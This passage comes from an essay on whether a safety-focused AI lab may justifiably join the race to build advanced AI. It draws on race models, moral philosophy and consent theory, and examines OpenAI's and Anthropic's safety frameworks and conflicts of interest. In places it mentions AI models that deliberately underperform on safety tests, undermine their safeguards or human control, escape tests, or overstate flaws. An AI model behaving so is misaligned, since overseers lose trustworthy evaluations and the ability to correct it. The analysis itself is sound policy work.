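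*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers a more encouraging result, from a model in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. If one company can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A cautious lab with public backing could have the same effect. This is the closest that formal theory comes to supporting Anthropic's plan, but it requires rivals to believe the commitment. They can believe that a publicly funded lab will go slowly, because it does not have to sell anything. A company that needs revenue to pay for its next model has a harder time persuading them, particularly when it keeps releasing some of the best models in the world.

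### How much another lab speeds up the race

Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for a leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension and says Anthropic has handled it imperfectly. In a footnote he adds that the method still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz focuses on that point. He says Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better practices, and draws other labs into both. He considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks improving them doesn't make up for speeding up the race to superintelligence, especially if Anthropic could influence the other labs from second place.

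Anthropic may once have intended to stay behind the frontier. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, summarises a critic's charge that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. It later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as frontier models. The account is hostile, and it alleges that leaders gave an impression, not that they made a promise. If it is right, Anthropic first planned to keep *a* small, then accepted a larger *a* in exchange for a better chance of being first and more influence over the other labs.

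Nobody can measure *a* directly, because nobody can observe how the years since 2021 would have gone without Anthropic. Economists and philosophers have instead built models of races. The best-known, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster is.

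If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. Here n is the number of teams and μ measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. Enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind losing, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster, three have 67% and five have 80%. More teams add danger because a team that drops a precaution suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. Halving the enmity removes the danger completely for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five.

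In one situation, the model could support a new lab's case. If each team knows its own skill but not the others', only unskilled teams gamble, and in a large field the winner is rarely unskilled. Adding teams can then make the race safer if skill matters enough. But the labs publish test scores for nearly every AI model they release, so they know a good deal about one another. When all the teams know one another's skill, adding teams always makes the modeled race more dangerous.

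Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams are more dangerous when they know about one another's abilities than when they know nothing. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result. Rivals may relax if they discover that they are far apart, but if they discover that they are close, as the leading labs are, they may cut corners to get ahead.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that firms may keep racing even when they expect the prize to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so each may as well try to win. A lab's leader could therefore sincerely dread AI and still build it, but this does not show that the lab's entry into the race made anyone safer.

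In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Each lab gets the whole benefit of arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed adds, and each new lab is another rival to beat. The third lab adds 22 percentage points because it shortens the time in which AI overtakes human scientists from about 28 months to 18. The fourth adds only 6 because it shortens that time by little more than three months.

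Applying the inequality to these figures gives an illustration, not a forecast. If, as in the earlier example, a careful lab is half as dangerous as a careless one and the example it sets removes a tenth of the others' risk, then a careful third lab with a one-in-three chance of winning would remove about 12 points of risk and add 22. A careful fourth lab, with a one-in-four chance, would remove about 15 and add 6, so the replacement argument holds for the fourth lab but not for the third. The argument works better for a lab that joins an already fast race than for one that made the race fast. On these assumptions, it fails for Anthropic if the company counts as the third serious competitor, after Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but it is stronger if the race was already fast in 2021.

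Competition may also make a careful lab less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played a simplified race and could develop technology safely or unsafely. Players reacted to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Executives, who have safety teams and lawyers, may act differently from players in a game. But if labs behave like the players, a careful lab that takes the lead makes its rivals more reckless, and one that falls behind may become reckless itself.

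Nobody knows whether *a* is above or below the limit. There is much better evidence that *a* is greater than zero, since the most prominent defender of the race to the top says it is. A lab that relies on the replacement argument therefore has to show a benefit large enough to outweigh a downside it admits, and so far the visible benefits are mostly policies and audits that other labs can easily adopt.

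### Why the most optimistic founder goes first

Suppose another lab would make the world slightly more dangerous, and several well-meaning people could each start one. They all honestly estimate how much good a new lab would do. Some underestimate it and do nothing, but the person with the highest estimate founds a lab, and everyone else bears the added risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name.

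In the model of the unilateralist's curse, each person acts if their own estimate of the benefit is above zero. If the true benefit is −1 and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting. The group acts too often because whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, not the average.

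The model assumes that the value of the act does not depend on who performs it, whereas frontier labs say it matters a great deal who builds. But the same selection effect applies to founders' beliefs about themselves. Founders have to judge how careful their company will be, how much others will copy it and how much it will speed up the race. Those who judge all three too favorably are the most likely to enter. The hope of getting rich, which the model leaves out, pushes in the same direction.

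Bostrom and colleagues borrow a remedy from auctions, where the winner has often overestimated what the item is worth. A sensible bidder offers less than his estimate, because winning would mean that everyone else thought the item was worth less. In one of their examples, each of four people should act only if he estimates the value of acting at above 1, rather than above zero. Similarly, a founder who calculates that his lab would reduce the risk by a single point should ask how many equally well-informed people had the same opportunity and turned it down.

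The curse also works in reverse, when an action needs everyone's agreement and any one party can block it. A joint pause requires every leading lab to agree, so the lab that likes the idea least can prevent it. Companies that each follow their own honest judgment can therefore start too many labs and agree to too few pauses.

### What would make a lab stop

The physicist Joseph Rotblat accepted a replacement argument and gave up his work when the argument no longer applied. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms might set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. Bostrom and colleagues relate that he first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's project. He later joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs. According to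 the introduction to *Rotblat Account*, he wanted to deter Hitler from using one.

Rotblat came to doubt that his work was justified, but he stayed because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut" (quoted in Underwood, 2009, *Joseph Rotblat*). Towards the end of 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project long before. He resigned and went back to England. Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for moral reasons.

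He could stop because his argument depended on one particular rival and would no longer apply if that rival dropped out. The labs' version depends only on "someone". If OpenAI stopped, Anthropic could point to Google or xAI, and if every other American company stopped, it could point to China. Each of these may be a real concern, but an argument that any new competitor can renew gives a lab no point at which to stop.

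The news also reached Rotblat late. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) wrote that British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They seem to have made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. For more than a year, people kept working to prevent a danger that had already passed. An AI lab could make the same mistake about its rivals. Similarly, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep racing because each learns too slowly that the other has stopped.

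Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed after the news. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) found that as their fear of a German bomb faded, many of them began to fear what would happen after the war. That fear was reasonable, but it was not why they had started, and able people on a large project can usually find another reason to continue.

Rotblat suffered for leaving, and his departure changed little at the time. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a Pugwash history blog, reports that security officers had compiled a thick file accusing him of spying, that his belongings disappeared on the train home, and that he was not free to tell his colleagues why he was going. His departure therefore could not persuade anyone else to follow. An AI lab that closed today could explain its reasons publicly, so his example does not show that the critics are wrong about what one lab's exit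 could do.

Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This goes further than the replacement argument requires. If safe AI were impossible and others were going to build AI anyway, a slightly less dangerous lab could still claim to lower the risk by continuing. To his credit, Amodei's promise implies that some risks are too great to take even then. But it depends on what he and his colleagues come to believe, and it doesn't specify what evidence would change their minds. A lab could name some in advance, such as a verified halt by its closest rivals or repeated escapes by its own models. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme, which was the news he had been waiting for.

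## Would a lower risk make building permissible, and would it give a right to decide?

Suppose a careful lab is right that the world is safer with it than without it. The lab would still need to show that it may build dangerous AI, and that it may decide how much danger everyone else has to accept. Medicine has the same problem on a smaller scale. Say 4 in 100 patients die when the best heart surgeon in a city performs a certain operation, and 8 in 100 die when her only colleague does it. Anyone having the operation should want her to do it. But however good her record, she may not operate on a man without his consent, because he might prefer her colleague, pills or no treatment at all.

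### The chemist and the keener man

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist replies that the work will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such objections and would push the research along faster. He wants George partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

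The philosopher Bernard Williams invented George for *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), his published debate with J. J. C. Smart. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and utilitarians, the best-known kind, think the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. On the utilitarian view, George should obviously take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. A careful lab can make the same argument with more at stake than one family's income. If its presence lowers the chance of a catastrophe, staying out would spare its founders from taking part in dangerous work but leave everyone at greater risk of dying.

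Williams thought this left out the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do". Consequentialists hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine he called negative responsibility. He tested it with a second story. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Their deaths would be a result of Jim's refusal, but Jim would not have made Pedro shoot, and a captain who told him "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. Similarly, if Anthropic closed and a careless competitor then lost control of a model, the competitor would be to blame. If Anthropic lost control of its own model, it could not blame the competitors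 it had hoped to restrain.

Yet Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot, but that George would be wrong to take the job. He left the difference largely unexplained, though he suggested it may matter that Jim's captives are real people standing in front of him. Another difference matters more for AI, which is that the captives are begging Jim to accept, while nobody whom the weapons might kill has asked George to work on them. The public has not asked the labs to build superintelligence on its behalf either.

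Williams is best known for a further objection, about integrity. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, and a utilitarian expects him to drop that commitment whenever other people's plans mean that dropping it would lead to a better outcome. This objection has little force against the labs, because a company has no life to build around a conviction, and many of the people who run or join one say that preventing an AI catastrophe is their deepest commitment. For them, building AI carefully is a way of acting on that commitment, though they are still responsible for what their own models do.

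Williams admitted that such stories, especially George's, arbitrarily rule out other courses of action. George cannot expose the laboratory, organise other chemists to refuse, or campaign for a ban. The founder of an AI company could have done any of these things.

### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

Jonathan Glover took this excuse as the title of a 1975 paper, which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He began with a scientist in George's position and with Britain's arms sales to South Africa, then pointed out that the excuse would also cover working as a hired killer or a torturer, since somebody will always be willing to do it. Hardly anyone thinks that this makes it acceptable to take the job. But as a consequentialist, Glover found the excuse hard to refute.

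Glover thought the common objection to the scientist's choice, "What if everyone did that?", fails. Described fully, the scientist's act is taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position did the same, the amount of research would not change. Ignoring what others will do is also dangerous. A country that disarms because every country should may be destroyed if no other country does. A lab could likewise argue that stopping alone would be dangerous.

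Glover had a better answer for people who say that their contribution is too small to matter. A hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one, so each bandit believes that he has harmed no one. But the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for his share. A lab that shortens the time for preparing safeguards by a few days has therefore done some harm, even if nobody could detect it.

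But Glover did not apply this rule to elections, where an extra vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing. The imaginary race in which dangerous AI arrives in 2028 as long as any two labs are running is similar, because a third lab does not change the date. By Glover's reasoning, the third lab does no harm unless its entry has other effects.

Glover thought those other effects usually gave the scientist good reason to refuse. A scientist who turns the job down can do useful research that whoever takes it might never have done. Refusing on principle also slightly lowers the standing of weapons work among colleagues and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job and secretly works slowly may find that the habit of deceit spreads to the rest of his life. Glover paid particular attention to what he called spirals, such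 as when people abandon a currency, which lowers confidence and leads more people to abandon it. Reputations can work in the same way. When a respected researcher joins an AI lab, it becomes easier for the next one to join, and departures make it harder for the others to stay.

Glover conceded that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. Someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could do much more good by refusing. On this reasoning, a leading lab has a weaker excuse for building than a small one, and a famous researcher has a weaker excuse for joining than an unknown engineer.

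Glover had little patience with refusing merely to keep one's hands clean. He named this attitude after the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave man may have to let lies rule the world but need not take part in them. Glover thought that someone with this attitude can let other people suffer so that he can stay virtuous. We may admire a man who cannot bring himself to shoot a captive and still think that he decided wrongly.

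The surgeon's case shows when that criticism applies. Suppose a patient asks her to operate and she refuses because she could not bear to lose him, so he goes to a colleague who is twice as likely to kill him. Glover could fairly call her refusal self-indulgent. But if the patient has refused the operation, her reason for not operating is that it is his body and he said no, which has nothing to do with her own moral purity. Those who object to the labs can likewise complain that they have refused the risk, and a founder does not answer that complaint by being willing to sacrifice his own moral purity.

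### Risk without agreement

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended a minimal state, described each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without permission. "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings," he wrote. A surgeon's cut, for example, is an assault unless the patient has agreed to it. Nozick then asked why people should not be free to cross any boundary as long as they paid for the damage.

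One of Nozick's answers is that full compensation gives the victim no share of the gain, since it leaves him only as well off as if nothing had happened. Suppose a company would pay up to $500 to dump waste on a man's field, and he would accept anything above $100. If they had to bargain beforehand, he would get some of the $400 difference. If the company may dump first and pay later, it owes him $100 and keeps the whole difference. Nozick called the bargained price market compensation. On this reasoning, a lab that exposes people to a risk and profits from it owes them a share of the gain as well as payment for any harm.

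Nozick also thought that payment cannot remove fear. A man who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and received $2,000 in compensation may think the neighbour lucky. If a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises him the same sum if it happens, he will spend the month jumping at noises. If such attacks were allowed, people who were never attacked would also be afraid, and nobody would compensate them. Nozick thought this gave the public an interest in forbidding the acts outright. Some injuries are also beyond compensation, and a person who plans to pay afterwards may not be able to afford it. In its own prospectus, Anthropic doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst case.

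The labs can reasonably reply that nobody can live without imposing some risk on strangers, as drivers and airlines do every day. Nozick agreed that forbidding every act that crosses someone's boundaries without consent would go too far, and he considered allowing some where getting consent beforehand is impossible or extremely expensive. No lab could ask eight billion people one by one. Doctors likewise operate on an unconscious accident victim without his permission, but they do so because he cannot answer and may die if they wait, and they start asking as soon as he wakes up. The public can already answer through its legislatures, however badly they represent it. Nozick's exception also did not extend to acts that spread general fear, and some heads of labs have themselves told the public to be afraid.

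The replacement argument depends on a question that Nozick raised and set aside. If someone's position was already getting worse, should compensation be measured from where he was or from where he was heading? A lab will choose the second. If the public faced a 30% risk anyway and the lab reduced it to 28%, the lab can say that it owes people nothing and perhaps deserves their thanks.

Suppose the surgeon learns that her careless colleague is about to operate on a man who has refused surgery. She could halve the man's chance of dying by operating on him first. Almost everyone would say she should instead stop her colleague, call the police or warn the patient. If she had tried all of that and failed, operating might be her least bad option, as shooting may be for Jim. A lower risk can therefore make building permissible, but only for a lab that has seriously tried to prevent the danger in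 other ways. One test is whether the lab supports rules that would stop it as well as its competitors.

A lab that a government ordered to stop might itself use Nozick's argument to ask for compensation. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that in his imagined society, the dominant protection company may forbid outsiders to enforce their own rights, because this endangers others, but it must compensate them. The lab's claim would be weaker than theirs, because the outsiders lose their means of defending themselves, while the lab would lose a product it had not yet built.

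### Joining a lab that should not be allowed to build

Joe Carlsmith took a job much like George's and published his reasons. He trained as a philosopher and spent about seven years studying the dangers of AI at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that Karnofsky used to run. In late 2025 he left to help Anthropic design the character of its models. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is harder on Anthropic than many critics are. He estimated a double-digit percentage chance that companies like Anthropic destroy humanity's future, and wrote that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". He thought that in a wiser world, none of them would be allowed to build superintelligence.

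Carlsmith also thought that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had spent much of a year working out the best plan he knew, which was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. People would have little experience with those systems and would struggle to check their work, and the systems might be trying to undermine human control. He did not think that cures or economic growth justified this gamble. The only viable justification he could see was that somebody else would otherwise build superintelligence.

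Carlsmith joined Anthropic because labs can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as studying the newest models and showing the public credible evidence of danger. He judged Anthropic unusually likely to do them, and thought that this probably outweighed its part in speeding up the race. But he was wary of counting on it to do anything that would badly hurt its business. He added that he might be right to work there even if the company did more harm than good. Employees usually strengthen whatever their employer is doing, but one person's work can also counteract it. He acknowledged that this left open whether taking the job is permissible, and he answered that question mainly with a strong intuition that some people he knows in AI companies are right to be there.

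George's story fits an employee like Carlsmith better than it fits a company. If Carlsmith turned down a job at Anthropic, it would go to somebody else, who might worry less, whereas founding a new lab adds a competitor. He resembles an anaesthetist who believes a hospital should not be operating on people without their consent, and who joins it so that fewer of them die. She may well save lives, but she also makes the hospital look more respectable. Carlsmith recognised that he might do the same for Anthropic, and wrote the essay partly to reduce that danger.

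One reader commented that Carlsmith's essay read like a complete case against taking the job, and complained that he had ignored the obvious alternative of working against the labs. The reader thought Carlsmith might have been very effective as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty to restrain them. Another reader replied that Carlsmith had simply weighed the considerations differently.

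The charge that he ignored this option is not quite fair, because Carlsmith considered the argument that safety-minded people should try to restrain AI from outside the companies. He answered that a pause is useful only if someone also learns how to make AI safe, and that a lab can help bring about restraint by sharing evidence and supporting regulation. This is a reason for some safety-minded people to work inside the labs, but it doesn't show that he should be one of them, and he chose not to explain how he had compared the job with his other options. The critic is right that this comparison matters most. George's older friend asks only who else would take the job, while Glover would also ask what else George could do with his time.

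Carlsmith thought that Anthropic might one day have to leave the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would. Even if he was right to join, the company may still be wrong to build dangerous AI, just as an anaesthetist may be right to reduce the deaths in a hospital that has no right to treat patients.

### A good service and an unwilling client

Even if building is permissible, that does not settle who has the right to decide. The political philosopher A. John Simmons explains why in *Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons, 1999). He describes justifying an institution as answering objections to it, such as that it does wrong or that something else would be better. A state is justified if it is morally acceptable and people are better off with it than without a state. Legitimacy is a state's exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, expect them to obey and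 use force if they do not. Simmons defends John Locke's view that a state can get that right only through its actual dealings with those people, above all their free and informed consent.

He compares the state with a business. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and cheap, and the world may be better for having it, but this does not give it a right to have you as a client or to bill you. In the same way, the surgeon's low death rate is a reason to choose her, but it does not give her a right to operate on anyone without their consent.

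If a lab had authority over the danger, its decision about how much risk is acceptable would bind other people, and a government that overruled it would be doing wrong. This would be true even though the lab gives the public no orders and has no police. Few lab leaders claim that much authority, and Amodei has asked for laws that would let governments block models. On Simmons's account, if a lab does more good than harm, people have good reason not to sabotage its safety work, and perhaps to help with it, but they have no duty to accept its judgment about the risks they face.

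A lab also cannot acquire authority by being popular. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a government legitimate when its subjects believe that it is. Simmons objects that a state could then make itself legitimate by indoctrinating people. Millions of chatbot users have not agreed to the next model just because they are satisfied with the current one, in the same way that a patient who admires his surgeon has not agreed to an operation.

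Immanuel Kant's case for the state might be used to show that a good institution can have a right to rule. He argued that nobody's rights are secure without a state, so everyone has a duty to join one and obey its laws. Someone might argue likewise that nobody is safe from AI unless somebody contains it, so everyone must accept the decisions of those who can. Simmons replies to Kant that the need for some state does not explain why a person must obey the particular state that claims authority over him. This objection is stronger against a lab, because a government or a treaty could meet the need for containment instead. Kant's reasoning also counts against rule by private companies, since he wanted people to leave a condition in which each relies on private judgment about everyone's rights.

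Consent is a hard standard for governments to meet too. Simmons notes that most people never chose the state they live in, so a lab could ask why it needs consent that its own regulator lacks. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants governments to authorise AI, but it does not strengthen the lab's own claim to authority.

### Whether people would do better by following a lab

Alongside the consent theory, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an instrumentalist one, which judges an authority by how well it helps people fulfil duties they already have. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known version, which gives the labs their best chance of justifying their claim to authority. As Himma explains in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Raz holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people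 it directs. Raz also holds that its authority is justified to the extent that those people are more likely to do what they have reason to do by following it than by relying on their own judgment.

After the operation, the surgeon tells her patient to lift nothing heavy for six weeks. He already has a reason to let the wound heal, and she knows far more about wounds than he does. He will do better if he obeys her than if he decides what to lift each morning based on how strong he feels. On Raz's view, she therefore has authority over what he lifts, even if he never agreed to it.

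Himma's title states the obvious objection that being wiser than someone does not entitle you to command them. Raz later answered part of it by adding that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Whether to have the operation is one of those matters. The surgeon knows that 4 patients in 100 die, but whether the patient should accept that risk depends on how much he wants to climb stairs again and what he would risk for it, and he is the one who knows that.

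A lab could meet Raz's test on narrow technical questions. If Anthropic tells a hospital that it must repair a particular program this week, the hospital will probably do better by complying than by trusting its own guess. But Anthropic's model often overstated the severity of flaws, so software maintainers who followed its ratings would have spent time on the wrong repairs.

A lab has a weaker case for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Its engineers can judge the model better than an ordinary citizen could, but a public institute with the same access might judge it as well or better, and the public would then do best to follow the institute. The lab must also decide for the public's reasons, which include staying alive and getting useful medicines but not staying ahead of rival labs. A lab has no special competence to decide whether to run a serious risk of extinction at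 all. Amodei may know better than anyone how likely a disaster is, but that knowledge doesn't settle whether other people should accept a 10% chance of it.

Someone would also have to check that the lab passes. The patient can trust the surgeon's record without understanding heart surgery, because the surgeon has operated hundreds of times and the hospital has counted the deaths. Outsiders could keep similar records of how often a lab's models escape from tests or help with crimes. Nobody can keep such a record for the loss of control over a superintelligence, because it has never happened, and people might not recover from the first failure. An inspector could examine the lab's methods instead, but Anthropic has told investors that its ability to measure its models' aims may decline. So nobody can yet show that people would do better by following a lab on the danger that matters most.

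The lab cannot settle the matter by vouching for itself. People who need an expert to judge a question usually cannot judge which expert is best either, so they depend on someone who can inspect the lab and does not gain from a favourable answer.

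## Conflicts of interest when a lab judges its own safety

Frontier labs mostly inspect themselves, and they gain a great deal from a favourable result. Suppose the referee of a girls' football final falls ill, and a player's father takes over because nobody else knows the rules. In the last minute, his daughter goes down in the penalty area. He may be very honest, and may even refuse her a penalty she deserves for fear of looking biased. The other parents can't tell how he decided, and he may not know himself. They can therefore object to the arrangement without accusing him of cheating, and critics can object to a lab judging its own safety on the same grounds.

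The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the general problem in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), an article for doctors. A professional's primary interest is the purpose the work is supposed to serve, such as a patient's health. Secondary interests include income, reputation and family. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to have too much influence on a judgment about the primary one, so it can exist even if every judgment is sound. Thompson saw nothing wrong with most secondary interests in themselves, since doctors have to earn a living. But outsiders can rarely discover a person's motives, so he thought rules should deal with the conditions rather than the motives.

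When a lab judges whether a model is safe enough, its primary interest should be the safety of everyone the model could hurt. Its secondary interests include revenue, its share price and its lead over rivals. These interests are hard to separate if the lab believes the world is safer when it leads, because it can then see an early release as a service to the public.

### Who sets the threshold and reads the result

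Labs set out their rules for dangerous models in documents called safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company makes nearly every decision itself, starting with which dangers to track. It chose biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, using five criteria of its own. One criterion is that OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. Dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure well go on a separate list for research, which includes models that deliberately do badly on safety tests and models that undermine their own safeguards. OpenAI takes some precautions against these dangers too, but it sets no specific thresholds for them.

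OpenAI set two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each danger it tracked. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them even during development. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. That is a serious promise, but somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and when a safeguard is good enough.

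Under OpenAI's safety framework, its own staff develop or choose the tests. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results and recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI can also rewrite any rule it finds inconvenient. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. So when the company rated its Astra model critical for cybersecurity in September, it also had to judge whether its own safeguards were strong enough for it to continue.

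At each step, someone whose employer wants to release the model has to make a judgment. OpenAI consults outside experts, but it also has practical reasons to make these judgments itself, because it knows its models best and there are no established thresholds for new abilities.

How a lab interprets a test result can matter as much as the test itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI were progressing at twice its normal rate and automation plausibly explained much of the increase. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without automation, so Anthropic has to estimate it, just as it has to estimate what would have happened without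 Anthropic when it defends its own existence.

Anthropic also had an early warning threshold for this danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's August report with access to private data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. A conflict of interest can most easily sway a close call like this, because a reasonable person could honestly decide it either way.

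### An outside grade for self-regulation

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared the labs' voluntary commitments with five other kinds of oversight. Rost asked the same six questions about each, taken from political theory, and gave each answer one of four grades: strong, adequate, strained or failing. These are the results for three of the questions:

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Power to correct or stop |
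|---|---|---|---|
| Software that advises American judges on sentences | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| US regulation of medical AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong |
| The European Union's AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained |
| The UK's AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Voluntary commitments by frontier labs | Failing | Failing | Strained |

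The labs' commitments failed on legitimacy because the labs write them, define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results without any democratic authorization. The commitments also failed to give the people affected a way to challenge decisions, or to provide a backup if a lab's own safety system breaks down. Rost acknowledged that the labs had invested more in safety than any law required.

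Rost both devised the framework and assigned the grades, and offers the grades as hypotheses for others to check. The six cases also cannot show whether oversight is weak because the technology is so capable or because the companies designed it that way. Rost judges legitimacy by whether an arrangement comes with public reasons that the people subject to it could reasonably accept. Labs do publish long explanations, so the failing grade depends on the stricter demand for authorization, which is fair when someone claims to decide for others.

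Two of the other grades are debatable. Rost graded the labs "strained" on correction because they can correct themselves, but the question was whether anyone outside can correct them, and Rost conceded that another reviewer might reasonably answer "failing". The accountability grade now looks a little harsh. Rost assumed that no outsider verified what labs reported about themselves, but METR has since begun to do some of this verification at Anthropic.

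### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

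OpenAI again relies on the replacement argument. If a careless rival has already given everyone a dangerous ability, a strict rule at OpenAI may inconvenience its customers without protecting anybody. The duty to announce a change is also useful because it lets critics dispute the change. But OpenAI decides whether all four conditions hold, and being more protective than a careless rival may require only weak safeguards.

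Anthropic made a larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic committed in its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced that policy with one that separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but the goals are "not hard commitments".

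The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is clearest in the rules for AI that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon. Anthropic thinks the danger calls for every developer of such a model to make a strong case that even skilled attackers are unlikely to steal it or trick it into helping. Its own promise is weaker. It will extend its existing protections to more kinds of request, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers about them. Anthropic expects to meet both standards for help with known weapons.

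Anthropic defended the change with a version of the replacement argument. If one developer paused alone, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its reasoning may be correct, although in Gan's model rivals slowed somewhat when one lab did.

A promise to stop is useful only if it holds when the lab has strong reasons to continue. Suppose a lab promises to stop at a certain level of risk, then raises the limit just before reaching it because its competitors are continuing and a careless one will take the lead if it stops. The lab has not broken its promise, it has announced the change openly, and it may even be right about its competitors. Others would still be foolish to rely on the new limit. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains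 that Anthropic's revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

The new policy is better than the old one in some ways. Anthropic must now publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and it aims to have outsiders review them. It has also promised to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, allows it to loosen its rules when a rival behaves badly. Anthropic also agrees with critics who say labs should not judge themselves, writing that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide whether a developer's argument for safety is adequate.

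### A warning and a release date

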